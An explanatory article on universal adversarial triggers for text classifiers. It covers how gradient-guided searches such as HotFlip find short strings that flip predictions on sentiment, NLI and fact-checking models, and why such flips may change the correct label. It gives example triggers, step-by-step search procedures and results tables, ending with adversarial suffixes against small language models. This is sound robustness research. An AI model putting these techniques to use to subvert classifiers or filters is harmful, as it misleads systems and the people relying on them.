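# Universal adversarial triggers for text classifiers: why they change the correct label and how a search can keep it

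## What is a universal adversarial trigger?

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed string of words that an attacker adds to every text of some class to push a text classifier towards an answer the attacker has chosen. The idea began with images and was extended to text in 2019. Triggers are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Some triggers are a single word, and the strongest are often words such as "nobody" or "none". Such words can change the meaning of the text, and with it the correct answer. The classifier's new answer may then be right, in which case the attack has exposed no fault.

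### Classifiers, gold labels and three tasks

A text classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks. The network receives the text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and ends by giving every label a probability. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. The loss measures how far off the probabilities are, and for classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that the network gives to a label $y$:

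$$L(y, x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The loss is about 0.1 when a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the correct labels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text, looking for words that lower the loss on a wrong label.

The correct label of a text, or gold label, is the answer a careful human reader would give. Dataset builders approximate it by asking several people. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five judgements on each of about 57,000 sentence pairs and took as gold any label that at least three of the five agreed on. The right answer can be in doubt even without an attack, since about 2% of the pairs got no gold label and all five judgements matched on only 58%.

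The first of three tasks that matter here is sentiment analysis, in which the classifier decides whether a passage is favourable or unfavourable. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the usual dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), built from 11,855 sentences of film reviews. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. One positive sentence is "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme".

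In natural language inference (NLI), one sentence, the premise, may entail a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) by showing people photo captions and asking them to write new ones. In an example from their instructions, given "Two dogs are running through a field", the sentence "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction). The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same photo, since otherwise there could be dogs in a field and pets on a couch at the same time.

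Fact checking here means deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information. The dataset is FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims. Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims and then altered them, for instance by paraphrasing them, negating them or swapping one entity for another. Most annotators had trouble negating a claim without simply adding "not", so the team redesigned its interface to discourage this. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Wikipedia supports it because one page says the riots took place in Los Angeles County and another says that county is the most populous.

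The FEVER guidelines set a strict standard for refutation. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, and Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to answer "not enough information" in this case. In the full FEVER task, a system also has to find the evidence. Trigger experiments skip that step and give the classifier the claim and evidence together, so the task closely resembles NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis.

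### What makes an example adversarial

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who worked on images. They took a picture $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network return a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

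Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. For every network they studied, they found changes that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such inputs as the result of small changes chosen to be the worst possible for the model. Usage for images has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two pictures that look identical but get different outputs.

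Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019), carried the definition over to text. A changed text $x'$ is an adversarial example made from $x$ if the classifier gives the two texts different labels while a human observer places them in the same class. With $g(x)$ for the gold label, that is

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad g(x') = g(x)$$

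A change is label-preserving if $g(x') = g(x)$. The definition requires this because a changed prediction is not always a mistake. Suppose the classifier was right about the original input, so $f(x) = g(x)$. If the prediction changes but the gold label doesn't, $f(x')$ must differ from $g(x')$, so the classifier has made a mistake. If the gold label changes too, $f(x')$ may be the label a careful reader would now give.

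Preserving the correct label is fairly easy with images. Szegedy and colleagues explicitly assume that imperceptibly small changes to an image do not normally change its class. People who cannot tell two images apart will give them the same label, so researchers can limit the size of the change $r$ instead of asking people to label the changed image.

Text has no such barely visible change. The smallest edit to the wording adds, removes or swaps one word, and that can be enough to change the correct label. Socher and colleagues replace "most" with "least" in the sentence about *Roger Dodger*, which turns praise into complaint. But a negative word does not always reverse the label. They also point out that a film that is "not terrible" is less bad than a terrible one, but not necessarily good.

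Before anyone published a trigger, researchers knew that changing a text could also change its correct label. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), states that an adversarial example defeats its purpose if the "should-be" output changes along with the model's output. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) gives negation as a case where a model "could be totally correct in changing its output". Later ratings by human readers suggest that word-based attacks often do alter meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants rated how well texts from such attacks kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.11, and no attack averaged better than 2.67.

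Those ratings are about meaning, however, and keeping the meaning is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, say that an adversarial input to a model that turns one text into another should mean the same as the original. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, add a sentence to the end of a paragraph and then ask the system a question about the paragraph. The added sentence changes the meaning by bringing in new information, but they count the example as valid as long as the sentence does not contradict the correct answer. A trigger is a similar addition, so it would be unfair to fault one for changing the meaning a little if every reader would still give the original label.

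### What "universal" adds

The method of Szegedy and colleagues starts afresh for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2017, asked whether a single change could work on nearly all of them. They looked for one vector $v$ such that

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

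where $\xi$ caps the size of the change and $1-\delta$ is the share of pictures whose prediction has to flip. Their algorithm goes through a sample of pictures one at a time. Wherever the current $v$ fails, it adds the smallest extra push that takes that picture over the classifier's decision boundary, and then brings $v$ back under the cap.

The vector could change each pixel value by at most 10, while the largest value in a picture averages about 250. A single vector flipped between 78% and 94% of the predictions on pictures not used in the search, depending on the network. A vector computed on one network, VGG-19, also flipped more than half of the predictions on each of the five others.

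The fooling ratio is the share of predictions that flip. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the most widely adopted measure of these attacks. The ratio does not take the gold label into account. This is not a problem for images, because the cap on $v$ already prevents the gold label from changing.

Three papers applied the idea to text in 2019. Behjati and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first universal attack on text classifiers, inserted the same sequence of words into every input. One of their sequences was the single word "abandonware", which made the classifier label many news stories as science and technology. Wallace, Feng and colleagues worked in parallel and introduced the name "universal adversarial triggers" in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They attacked sentiment and NLI classifiers,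 as well as systems that answer questions or generate text.

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, objected that the words Behjati and colleagues insert are unlikely to preserve the text's syntax or meaning. Gao and Oates stayed closer to the image work by adding the same small vector, capped in size, to the embedding of every token. But a small change to the embeddings may not be small for a reader. When they turn the changed embeddings back into words, "the bears sniffed" becomes "a bears sniffed" in one example. The classifier in that example labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. Its label changes from acceptable to unacceptable, which is correct for the new sentence.

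A trigger in the sense of Wallace and colleagues is a string $t$ of one or more tokens. The attacker attaches it to every input of the source class, the class under attack, and wants the model to predict the target class $\tilde{y}$ instead. The search, which uses gradients of the loss, looks for the string with the lowest average loss on that target:

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y},\, t \oplus x)\big]$$

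where $t \oplus x$ is the input with the trigger attached. Compared with the image version, a piece is missing. The cap on the size of the change has gone, and no term for the gold label has taken its place. The same gap opens in the work of Behjati and colleagues, even though their own definition of an adversarial example requires a human to see the class as unchanged.

Wallace and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting a universal attack. Someone who has the string can use it without access to the model, and can share it with people who couldn't have run the search themselves. In one of their scenarios, adding a sentence to a fake news article makes a classifier accept it as legitimate. Strings found on one model often work on others, so an attacker can run the search on their own model without access to the target.

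Their other reason concerns research. A word that flips the prediction on one review may reveal little beyond that review, whereas a word that flips thousands is evidence of a general link the model has learned between words and labels. But using the same trigger on so many texts makes it harder to check that the gold label still holds. An attacker who changes a single review can reread it, but nobody rereads the thousands of texts that a trigger is put in front of, and it may well change the correct label of some and not others.

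### "zoning tapping fiennes" and "none"

Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search on film reviews so that it would not return something like "amazing". To turn positive predictions negative, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". One of the reviews calls its film "thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful", and adding the three words to the front switches the classifier's prediction to negative. A human reader would be puzzled by the opening but would still take the review as praise, so the gold label is still positive and the classifier is wrong.

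The other case comes from fact checking. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a classifier they had trained on FEVER, and "none" was a common trigger for changing its prediction on supported claims to "refuted". Adding "none" to the claim about the riots would produce a string that begins "none The Rodney King riots took place". Atanasova and colleagues argue that "none" changes the meaning of a claim so drastically that "refuted" becomes the correct label, which would mean the classifier answered correctly. Their reading is plausible, but the string is not an English sentence, and another reader might take "none" for a stray word and still call the claim supported.

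Accuracy is computed against the labels people gave the original texts, so every flipped prediction counts as an error, even when the trigger has changed the correct label and the new prediction is right. We therefore can't use accuracy alone to determine how many flips are mistakes.

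## How does the search find a trigger?

How many of a trigger's flips are mistakes depends on which strings the search returns, and so on what the search minimises. With cross-entropy as the loss, the universal objective of Wallace and colleagues becomes

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[-\log p(\tilde{y} \mid t \oplus x)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of source-class texts. In practice, the attacker estimates the average from batches of labelled examples. Wallace and colleagues search on the development set and measure the result on a separate test set, so the trigger has to work on texts that played no part in choosing it.

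The attacker wants to flip predictions, and the loss is only a proxy for that. If a trigger raises the target's probability on a review from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss on that review falls by 2.3 but the prediction does not change. The attacker minimises the loss anyway because it has a useful gradient, while the number of flips does not.

### Why gradient descent does not work directly on words

An attacker on an image classifier can follow the gradient in small steps by changing pixels slightly, but moving the embedding of "the" slightly in the direction that lowers the loss produces a vector that belongs to no word. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) warn in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that descent in embedding space can end far from any valid text. They attacked dense retrievers, which find passages for a query by comparing vectors, but classifiers have the same problem.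 One way around it is to search a continuous space whose points a text generator turns into phrases.

The attacker could also try every word. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues attacked film-review classifiers with a vocabulary of 17,356 words. Testing each word as a one-word trigger would take 17,356 runs over the batch, which is slow but possible. For three words, there are about 5.2 trillion combinations. Su and colleagues calculate that there are about $10^{135}$ for a passage of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500.

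### HotFlip: estimating every swap from one gradient

HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues developed it for single characters in *HotFlip* (2017). In one of their examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed a classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

The derivation starts by writing a word as a one-hot vector $z$, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying $z$ by the embedding matrix gives that word's embedding. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that this multiplication has a derivative, whereas the equivalent table lookup does not. The attacker can therefore compute how the loss would respond to a small change in any entry of $z$.

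Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ lowers entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a}$$

By the chain rule, each of these derivatives is the dot product of a word's embedding with the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. Writing $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the two embeddings gives

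$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_a} L$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues choose the swap that they estimate will most increase the loss on the correct label. Wallace and colleagues want to lower the loss on the target label, so they choose the word $b$ with the most negative score.

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient. The search then computes one dot product per vocabulary word. For every model Wallace and colleagues attacked, all the dot products together take less computation than another forward pass. Li and colleagues drop $e_a$, which is the same for every candidate, and score the whole vocabulary by multiplying the embedding matrix by the gradient.

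Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current word's embedding is $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the gradient of the loss there is $(1, -2)$, so the loss falls when the first number goes down or the second goes up.

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from current word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3 |
| B | (−0.4, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 |
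| C | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |

The search picks A because it has the lowest score. A's first number moves in the wrong direction, but the large rise in its second number outweighs that. C would raise the loss.

### The loop

The attacker first chooses the trigger's length. Longer triggers are more effective and shorter ones are less conspicuous. The search of Wallace and colleagues then runs as follows:

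1. Fill the trigger with copies of "the" and attach it to every text in a batch of source-class examples.
2. Run the model on the batch and average the gradient of the target loss at each trigger position.
3. At the leftmost position, score every vocabulary word with the estimate above and keep the $k$ best.
4. Put each of the $k$ words into the trigger, compute the real loss on the batch and keep the best word.
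5. Do the same at the remaining positions, then take a new batch and repeat until the trigger settles.

For film reviews, the search started from "the the the" and used 20 candidates per position. For SNLI, it started from a single "the" in front of the hypothesis and used 40 candidates. It also averaged the gradients of two different SNLI models so that the trigger would work against both.

The search's starting point made little difference. Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they started from the token nearest the average of all embeddings. When they ran the search several times from random starts, each run ended at about the same loss, and they concluded that a model has several effective triggers. An attacker may therefore be able to choose among triggers of similar strength, including ones that differ in how they affect the correct label.

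Computing the score requires a fixed embedding for every candidate, which some models do not have. ELMo, a network that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, has no table of word embeddings to search, so Wallace and colleagues replaced characters instead of words. Other models split words into pieces, and after a replacement the new text may split into different pieces. Wallace and colleagues therefore turned the trigger back into text after each replacement and split it again. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only whole words.

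The loop above keeps one trigger at a time, while beam search keeps several. With a beam of size $b$, the attacker extends each of the $b$ current strings with $k$ candidates at the next position, computes the actual loss of all $bk$ results and keeps the best $b$. The search can therefore keep a word that looks second-best at first but combines well with a later one.

Wallace and colleagues found that beam search brought little or no improvement for classification, and they used a beam of 1 for word triggers on both film reviews and SNLI. It helped substantially in attacks on systems that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph, probably because word order matters more there. One trigger made such a system give the attacker's chosen answer to 31.6% of "why" questions, and shuffling the words surrounding that answer cut the average rate to 1.7%. In a one-word trigger, as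 in the SNLI attack, there is no later word for a second-best candidate to combine with. In a three-word sentiment trigger, each word may push the prediction largely on its own.

### Where the estimate misleads

The score is calculated as if the loss kept changing at the rate it has at the current word, which can be wrong over a long jump. Suppose that in the toy case the real change in loss is the score plus the squared distance from the current word. The squared distance is 0.73 for A and 0.40 for B, so the real changes are −0.57 for A and −0.60 for B. An attacker who tests both words will find that B is better, although A has the better score.

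Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of possible swaps with a ranking by true effect on a dense retriever. The best swap was the gradient's first choice 9% of the time and among its top ten 58% of the time. If classifiers behave similarly, an attacker who takes the top-scoring word will usually miss the best one, but an attacker who tests 20 or 40 candidates will often find it. This is consistent with the results of Wallace and colleagues, which improved greatly when they tested more candidates by real loss.

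*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, instead considers only nearby tokens, because a first-order estimate is most accurate close to the current point. As a result, it can't select a strong word far from the current one until the search has moved closer to it.

A search can find strong triggers without a gradient, just by measuring each candidate's real loss. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several searches for three-word triggers on film reviews. The simplest drew random words from the vocabulary and kept those with the best real loss.

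| Search | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gradient step, then nearest word | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Random words, chosen by real loss | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Search of Wallace and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On positive reviews, random sampling did almost as well as the gradient search. The gradient made more difference on negative reviews. But this test was easy for random sampling because the triggers it found were strings of opinion words, such as "pointless sooooo lifeless", which are common in a film-review vocabulary. Random sampling would probably do worse where few words work as triggers.

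### Stepping first and finding a word afterwards

The weakest search in that comparison resembles the method of Behjati and colleagues. They start from random words. For each text in turn, they compute the gradient at every trigger word, take a step in embedding space and replace the word with the vocabulary word nearest to the point they reach, by cosine similarity (which compares the angle between two vectors). This is a form of projected gradient descent, in which each step may leave the set of allowed points and a projection brings it back. The method can push predictions towards a chosen class or away from the correct one. In the second case, each step moves in the direction that increases the loss for the correct label.

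Wallace and colleagues tried a version that measures ordinary straight-line distance, and found that it converged more slowly than their own search. The algebra suggests why. After a step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient, the nearest word is the one that minimises

$$(e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_a} L + \frac{\|e_b - e_a\|^2}{2\alpha}$$

The first term is the HotFlip score and the second is a penalty on distance. With a small $\alpha$, the penalty dominates. In the toy case, the current word is the nearest for any step below 0.2, so the search keeps it. Steps between 0.2 and 0.55 lead to B, and longer steps lead to A.

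The penalty sometimes helps. With a step of 0.5, it equals the squared distance that made B the better word in the example above, so the lookup picks B without a test. But the attacker doesn't know in advance which step size suits a given loss. Arockiaraj and colleagues used what they describe as a small step, so the poor results for this search in their comparison may be due as much to the step size as to the method.

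### Searching without training data

All these searches use texts similar to the ones under attack. An attacker may have a copy of the model but not its training data. Two groups showed in 2021 that the search often doesn't need real data.

*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) replaces the real examples in the trigger search with generated texts called class impressions. To make one, the method starts from "the the ... the" and uses the HotFlip score to swap words until the model is as confident as possible that the string belongs to a given class. One impression of a positive review begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". The method repeats this with different lengths and starting words, then runs the usual trigger search on the impressions. It used 300 impressions for film reviews, in place of 900 real reviews, and 400 for SNLI, in place of 9,000 real pairs.

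Triggers found with class impressions were about as strong as those found with real data. On positive reviews, the search on real texts found "worthless endurance useless" and the search on impressions found "useless endurance useless". Both cut accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%. The class impressions for SNLI are unreadable (one premise begins "zucchini restrooms swimming golds"), but the search on them found the same top trigger for entailment pairs as the search on real data, "nobody". It cut one model's accuracy to 0.06%.

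Two details weaken the result. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary for the film reviews, yet "useless" appears twice in their trigger. They also motivate the work with Google's sentiment service, which keeps its training data private and returns only scores. An attacker could not run their method directly on such a service, because the method needs gradients.

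Li and colleagues consider class impressions unnecessary. Their attack needs only one text from outside the target class, which the attacker can write by hand. The gradient from a single text is unreliable because a tiny change in a neural network's input can abruptly change its output. They therefore make ten variants of the text in embedding space and combine their gradients. One version of the attack makes the variants by adding a little random noise to the embeddings, and the other by taking evenly spaced points on the straight line from zero to the original embeddings. The search then scores the vocabulary as before.

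The results varied widely with the model. On film reviews, the noise version and the search of Wallace and colleagues each moved 53% of the inputs to the target class against an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word). On Yelp reviews, the version with evenly spaced points reached 100% against an LSTM, while the search on real data reached 55%. Against a convolutional network (which looks at short runs of words) on the same dataset, the search on real data reached 100% and both versions of the new attack reached 0%.

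The data-free search found 16 of the 21 trigger words that the data-based search found for film reviews, but only 1 of the 8 for Yelp. Li and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from Yelp's much larger vocabulary of about 747,000 words. A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that either search failed, because one model can have several triggers of similar strength. Where the overlap is high, the trigger seems to depend mainly on the model and hardly at all on the content of individual texts.

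### No term for the gold label

When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip from characters to words, they added rules to preserve the meaning of the sentence. They allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common function words. Under these rules they could build only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly.

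Those rules compare a new word with the word it replaces. A trigger doesn't replace any word of the original text, since the search starts from an added "the", and similarity to "the" doesn't show whether the correct label is unchanged. A check would have to compare the whole text with and without the trigger. Atanasova and colleagues added a similarity term to their search for this purpose.

The universal objective includes no such check, since the gold label of the changed text, $g(t \oplus x)$, does not appear in it. It ranks two strings equally if they give the same average loss, even if one leaves every gold label intact and the other changes them all.

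## How well do triggers work, and on which models?

Adding one word could cut the accuracy of 2019 classifiers on a whole class of inputs from about 90% to almost zero. Results on later models range from complete success to almost no effect, depending on the architecture, the embeddings and the task. All the figures in these experiments measure changed predictions, and treating those changes as mistakes assumes that the gold label stayed the same.

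### Film reviews and SNLI in 2019

Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier built on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions. It labelled 86.4% of SST sentences correctly as positive or negative. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of positive reviews cut its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. With either trigger, the classifier mislabelled most of the reviews and did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 50%.

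Longer triggers did more damage, but each extra word added less. One word lowered accuracy on positive reviews by about 40 points, to 46%. Two more words lowered it by another 17 points, and going from three words to ten lowered it by only 16 more, to 13%.

Each trigger for a second classifier, which used ELMo embeddings, was a single four-character "word". Adding "u^{b" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding "m&s~" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. These drops are smaller, but "u^{b" seems unlikely to make a positive review negative, so nearly all of the 38 points lost on positive reviews are probably real mistakes by the classifier.

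When a trigger contains opinion words, it is harder to be sure that the classifier's answers are wrong. In the comparison by Arockiaraj and colleagues, "sucks lifeless lifeless" cut accuracy on positive reviews to 9%, and even "bad bad bad", which they picked by hand, cut it to 38%. Some readers might call a rave review mixed, or even negative, if it opened with "sucks lifeless lifeless". That trigger causes a larger drop than "zoning tapping fiennes", but more of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

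For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put a one-word trigger in front of the hypothesis. They ran the search on two models: ESIM, which runs LSTMs over both sentences before comparing them, and Decomposable Attention (DA), which compares the sentences word by word. Both used GloVe, a standard set of pre-trained word embeddings. They did not use a third model, DA-ELMo, in the search. It had the DA architecture with ELMo embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the first of the five triggers they list for each class.

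| Gold label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

All five entailment triggers worked about as well as "nobody", but they did not all move predictions to the same label. On DA, "nobody" moved 99.4% of entailment pairs to contradiction, while "championship" moved 98.4% to neutral.

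Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs. The five triggers lowered it by an average of 8 points on ESIM, 18 on DA and 19 on DA-ELMo, and the models labelled the pairs that flipped as neutral. With "joyously" in front, DA labelled only 0.03% of contradiction pairs as entailment, down from 5.1% without a trigger. Wallace and colleagues suspect that these models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, an overlap that one fixed word cannot create for every pair. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found the same imbalance in a later pre-trained model, with large drops on entailment and neutral pairs and a smaller one on contradictions.

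The DA-ELMo column shows that a trigger can work on a model that wasn't used in the search. On entailment and contradiction pairs, DA-ELMo lost slightly more accuracy on average than the two models attacked directly. On neutral pairs, it lost 64 points, about the same as DA and less than ESIM's 81. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because all three models were trained on SNLI. If a trigger exploits a link between words and labels in the training data, it should work on any model that learned that link.

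A phrase chosen without any search can do similar damage. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023) added "and false is not true" to the end of every SNLI validation example. ELECTRA-small, a compact pre-trained model, then correctly labelled only 7% of the entailment pairs, compared with 73% of the neutral pairs and 93% of the contradictions. The added phrase is true whatever the photo shows, so it cannot logically turn an entailment into anything else, and a changed gold label is a poor explanation for the model's errors on those pairs.

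### Architecture and embeddings

Li and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' search to compare different kinds of classifier. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and self-attention networks, in which each word's representation draws on all the other words. They trained four versions of each architecture. One learned its embeddings from scratch, and the others used GloVe, FastText (another set of fixed word embeddings) or the output of BERT, a large pre-trained network that represents each word in its context. The triggers were three words long, and the target label was "negative" for film and Yelp reviews and "business" for news stories.

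The table gives the percentage of texts from outside the target class that the classifier put in that class when the trigger was present. This includes texts it would have misclassified without the trigger, so at a rate of 10% or 15% the trigger may have changed few predictions.

| Texts | Architecture | From scratch | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 53 | 43 | 85 | 43 |
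| Film reviews | Convolutional | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Film reviews | Self-attention | 43 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 55 | 81 | 58 | 16 |
| Yelp reviews | Convolutional | 100 | 91 | 100 | 24 |
| Yelp reviews | Self-attention | 15 | 97 | 98 | 10 |
| News stories | LSTM | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| News stories | Convolutional | 100 | 88 | 100 | 4 |
| News stories | Self-attention | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

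Without BERT, the convolutional networks failed almost completely on all three datasets, possibly because of their design. Each of the network's 24 filters slides along the text and passes on only its strongest response. If a trigger word produces that response, the rest of the text has no effect on the filter's output. An LSTM reads the trigger first, so later words can weaken its effect. That may be why the LSTMs without BERT ranged from 20% to 85%.

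Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention is more robust than the other two architectures. Their results support this for news stories and for Yelp reviews with embeddings learned from scratch. With GloVe or FastText embeddings, however, triggers changed the self-attention networks' predictions for 97% to 100% of the reviews, a higher share than for any of the LSTMs.

BERT made a bigger difference. In seven of the nine BERT versions, the success rate was below 25%. Li and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only the small network on top, to separate the weaknesses of the embeddings from those of the architecture. Developers often fine-tune BERT instead, training all its weights on the task, and the low rates do not apply to fine-tuned models.

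Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They adapted the 2019 search to look for the trigger that most changed the model's own output, so it needed no gold labels. They report the fooling rate, the share of all predictions that change.

| Task | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 6 tokens |
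|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 42–46% | 50–51% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 42–51% | 48–53% |
| MRPC (are the sentences paraphrases?) | 48–71% | 68–71% |
| MNLI (NLI on varied kinds of text) | 26–38% | 33–38% |
| RTE (entailment or not) | 6–8% | 9–11% |

A fooling rate of 50% on the film reviews in SST-2 may be close to the maximum. The dataset has about as many positive reviews as negative ones. If a trigger pushes every review towards "negative", it can only change the predictions for the half that the model called positive. A rate of 50% would then mean that almost every positive prediction flipped.

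Fine-tuned BERT therefore looks much weaker than the frozen version, but the two groups also allowed different words. Li and colleagues barred sentiment words, although "Horrible" and "inedible" still turned up in their Yelp triggers. Tsymboi and colleagues removed only symbols, special tokens and unused words, so some of their flips on film reviews may be correct responses to opinion words. They did consider the gold label when choosing tasks, and left out a grammaticality dataset because a trigger would probably make most of its grammatical sentences ungrammatical.

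### Transfer between these models

Li and colleagues also tested whether triggers found on one model worked on the others. They divided the success rate by that of a direct attack on the target model, so 100% means that the transferred trigger worked as well as one made for that model. Film-review triggers from the LSTM with GloVe reached 82% to 100% on the five other GloVe and FastText models but only 2% to 12% on the BERT models. Triggers from the LSTM with BERT reached at least 100% on the two other BERT models but at most 10% on the GloVe and FastText models. An attacker who knows which embeddings a classifier uses may therefore be able to find a good trigger without knowing its architecture. Transfer was less consistent on Yelp, where triggers from the LSTM with GloVe reached 73% on the GloVe self-attention network but 31% on the convolutional one.

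Triggers transfer less well between fine-tuned models. When Tsymboi and colleagues moved three-token film-review triggers between BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the triggers changed 18% to 37% of predictions, compared with 42% to 46% on the models they came from. The team got better transfer by searching for triggers that disturb one of the network's hidden layers rather than its final output. Across three tasks, this raised the fooling rate on other models by an average of 9.3 points, while the triggers remained about as effective on the original model.

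### Language models as zero-shot classifiers

All the classifiers so far were trained on the task under attack. A general language model can classify a text zero-shot, without training or worked examples for the task. The user describes the task in a prompt, and the model's answer is the label word it gives the highest probability.

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, attacked three small models used in this way: Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B. They inserted a suffix of 4 to 10 tokens between the prompt and the words "The answer is:". Their search gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the suffix. It uses the weighted average of the token embeddings in place of a real token, which makes ordinary gradient descent possible. The final suffix takes the most probable token at each position.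 The search looks for a single suffix that pushes the model away from the correct answer across five tasks, without aiming for a particular wrong answer. The suffix cannot contain label words such as "yes".

One four-token suffix found by the search was "dash OleDb dangling haste". The table gives each model's accuracy without a suffix, in per cent, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points with a four-token suffix. The search used only Qwen2, so the other two columns show how well the suffixes transfer to other models.

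| Task | Qwen2 | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91 (−17.2) | 71 (−28.9) | 45 (−2.3) |
| RTE | 83 (−5.5) | 57 (−14.1) | 57 (−9.4) |
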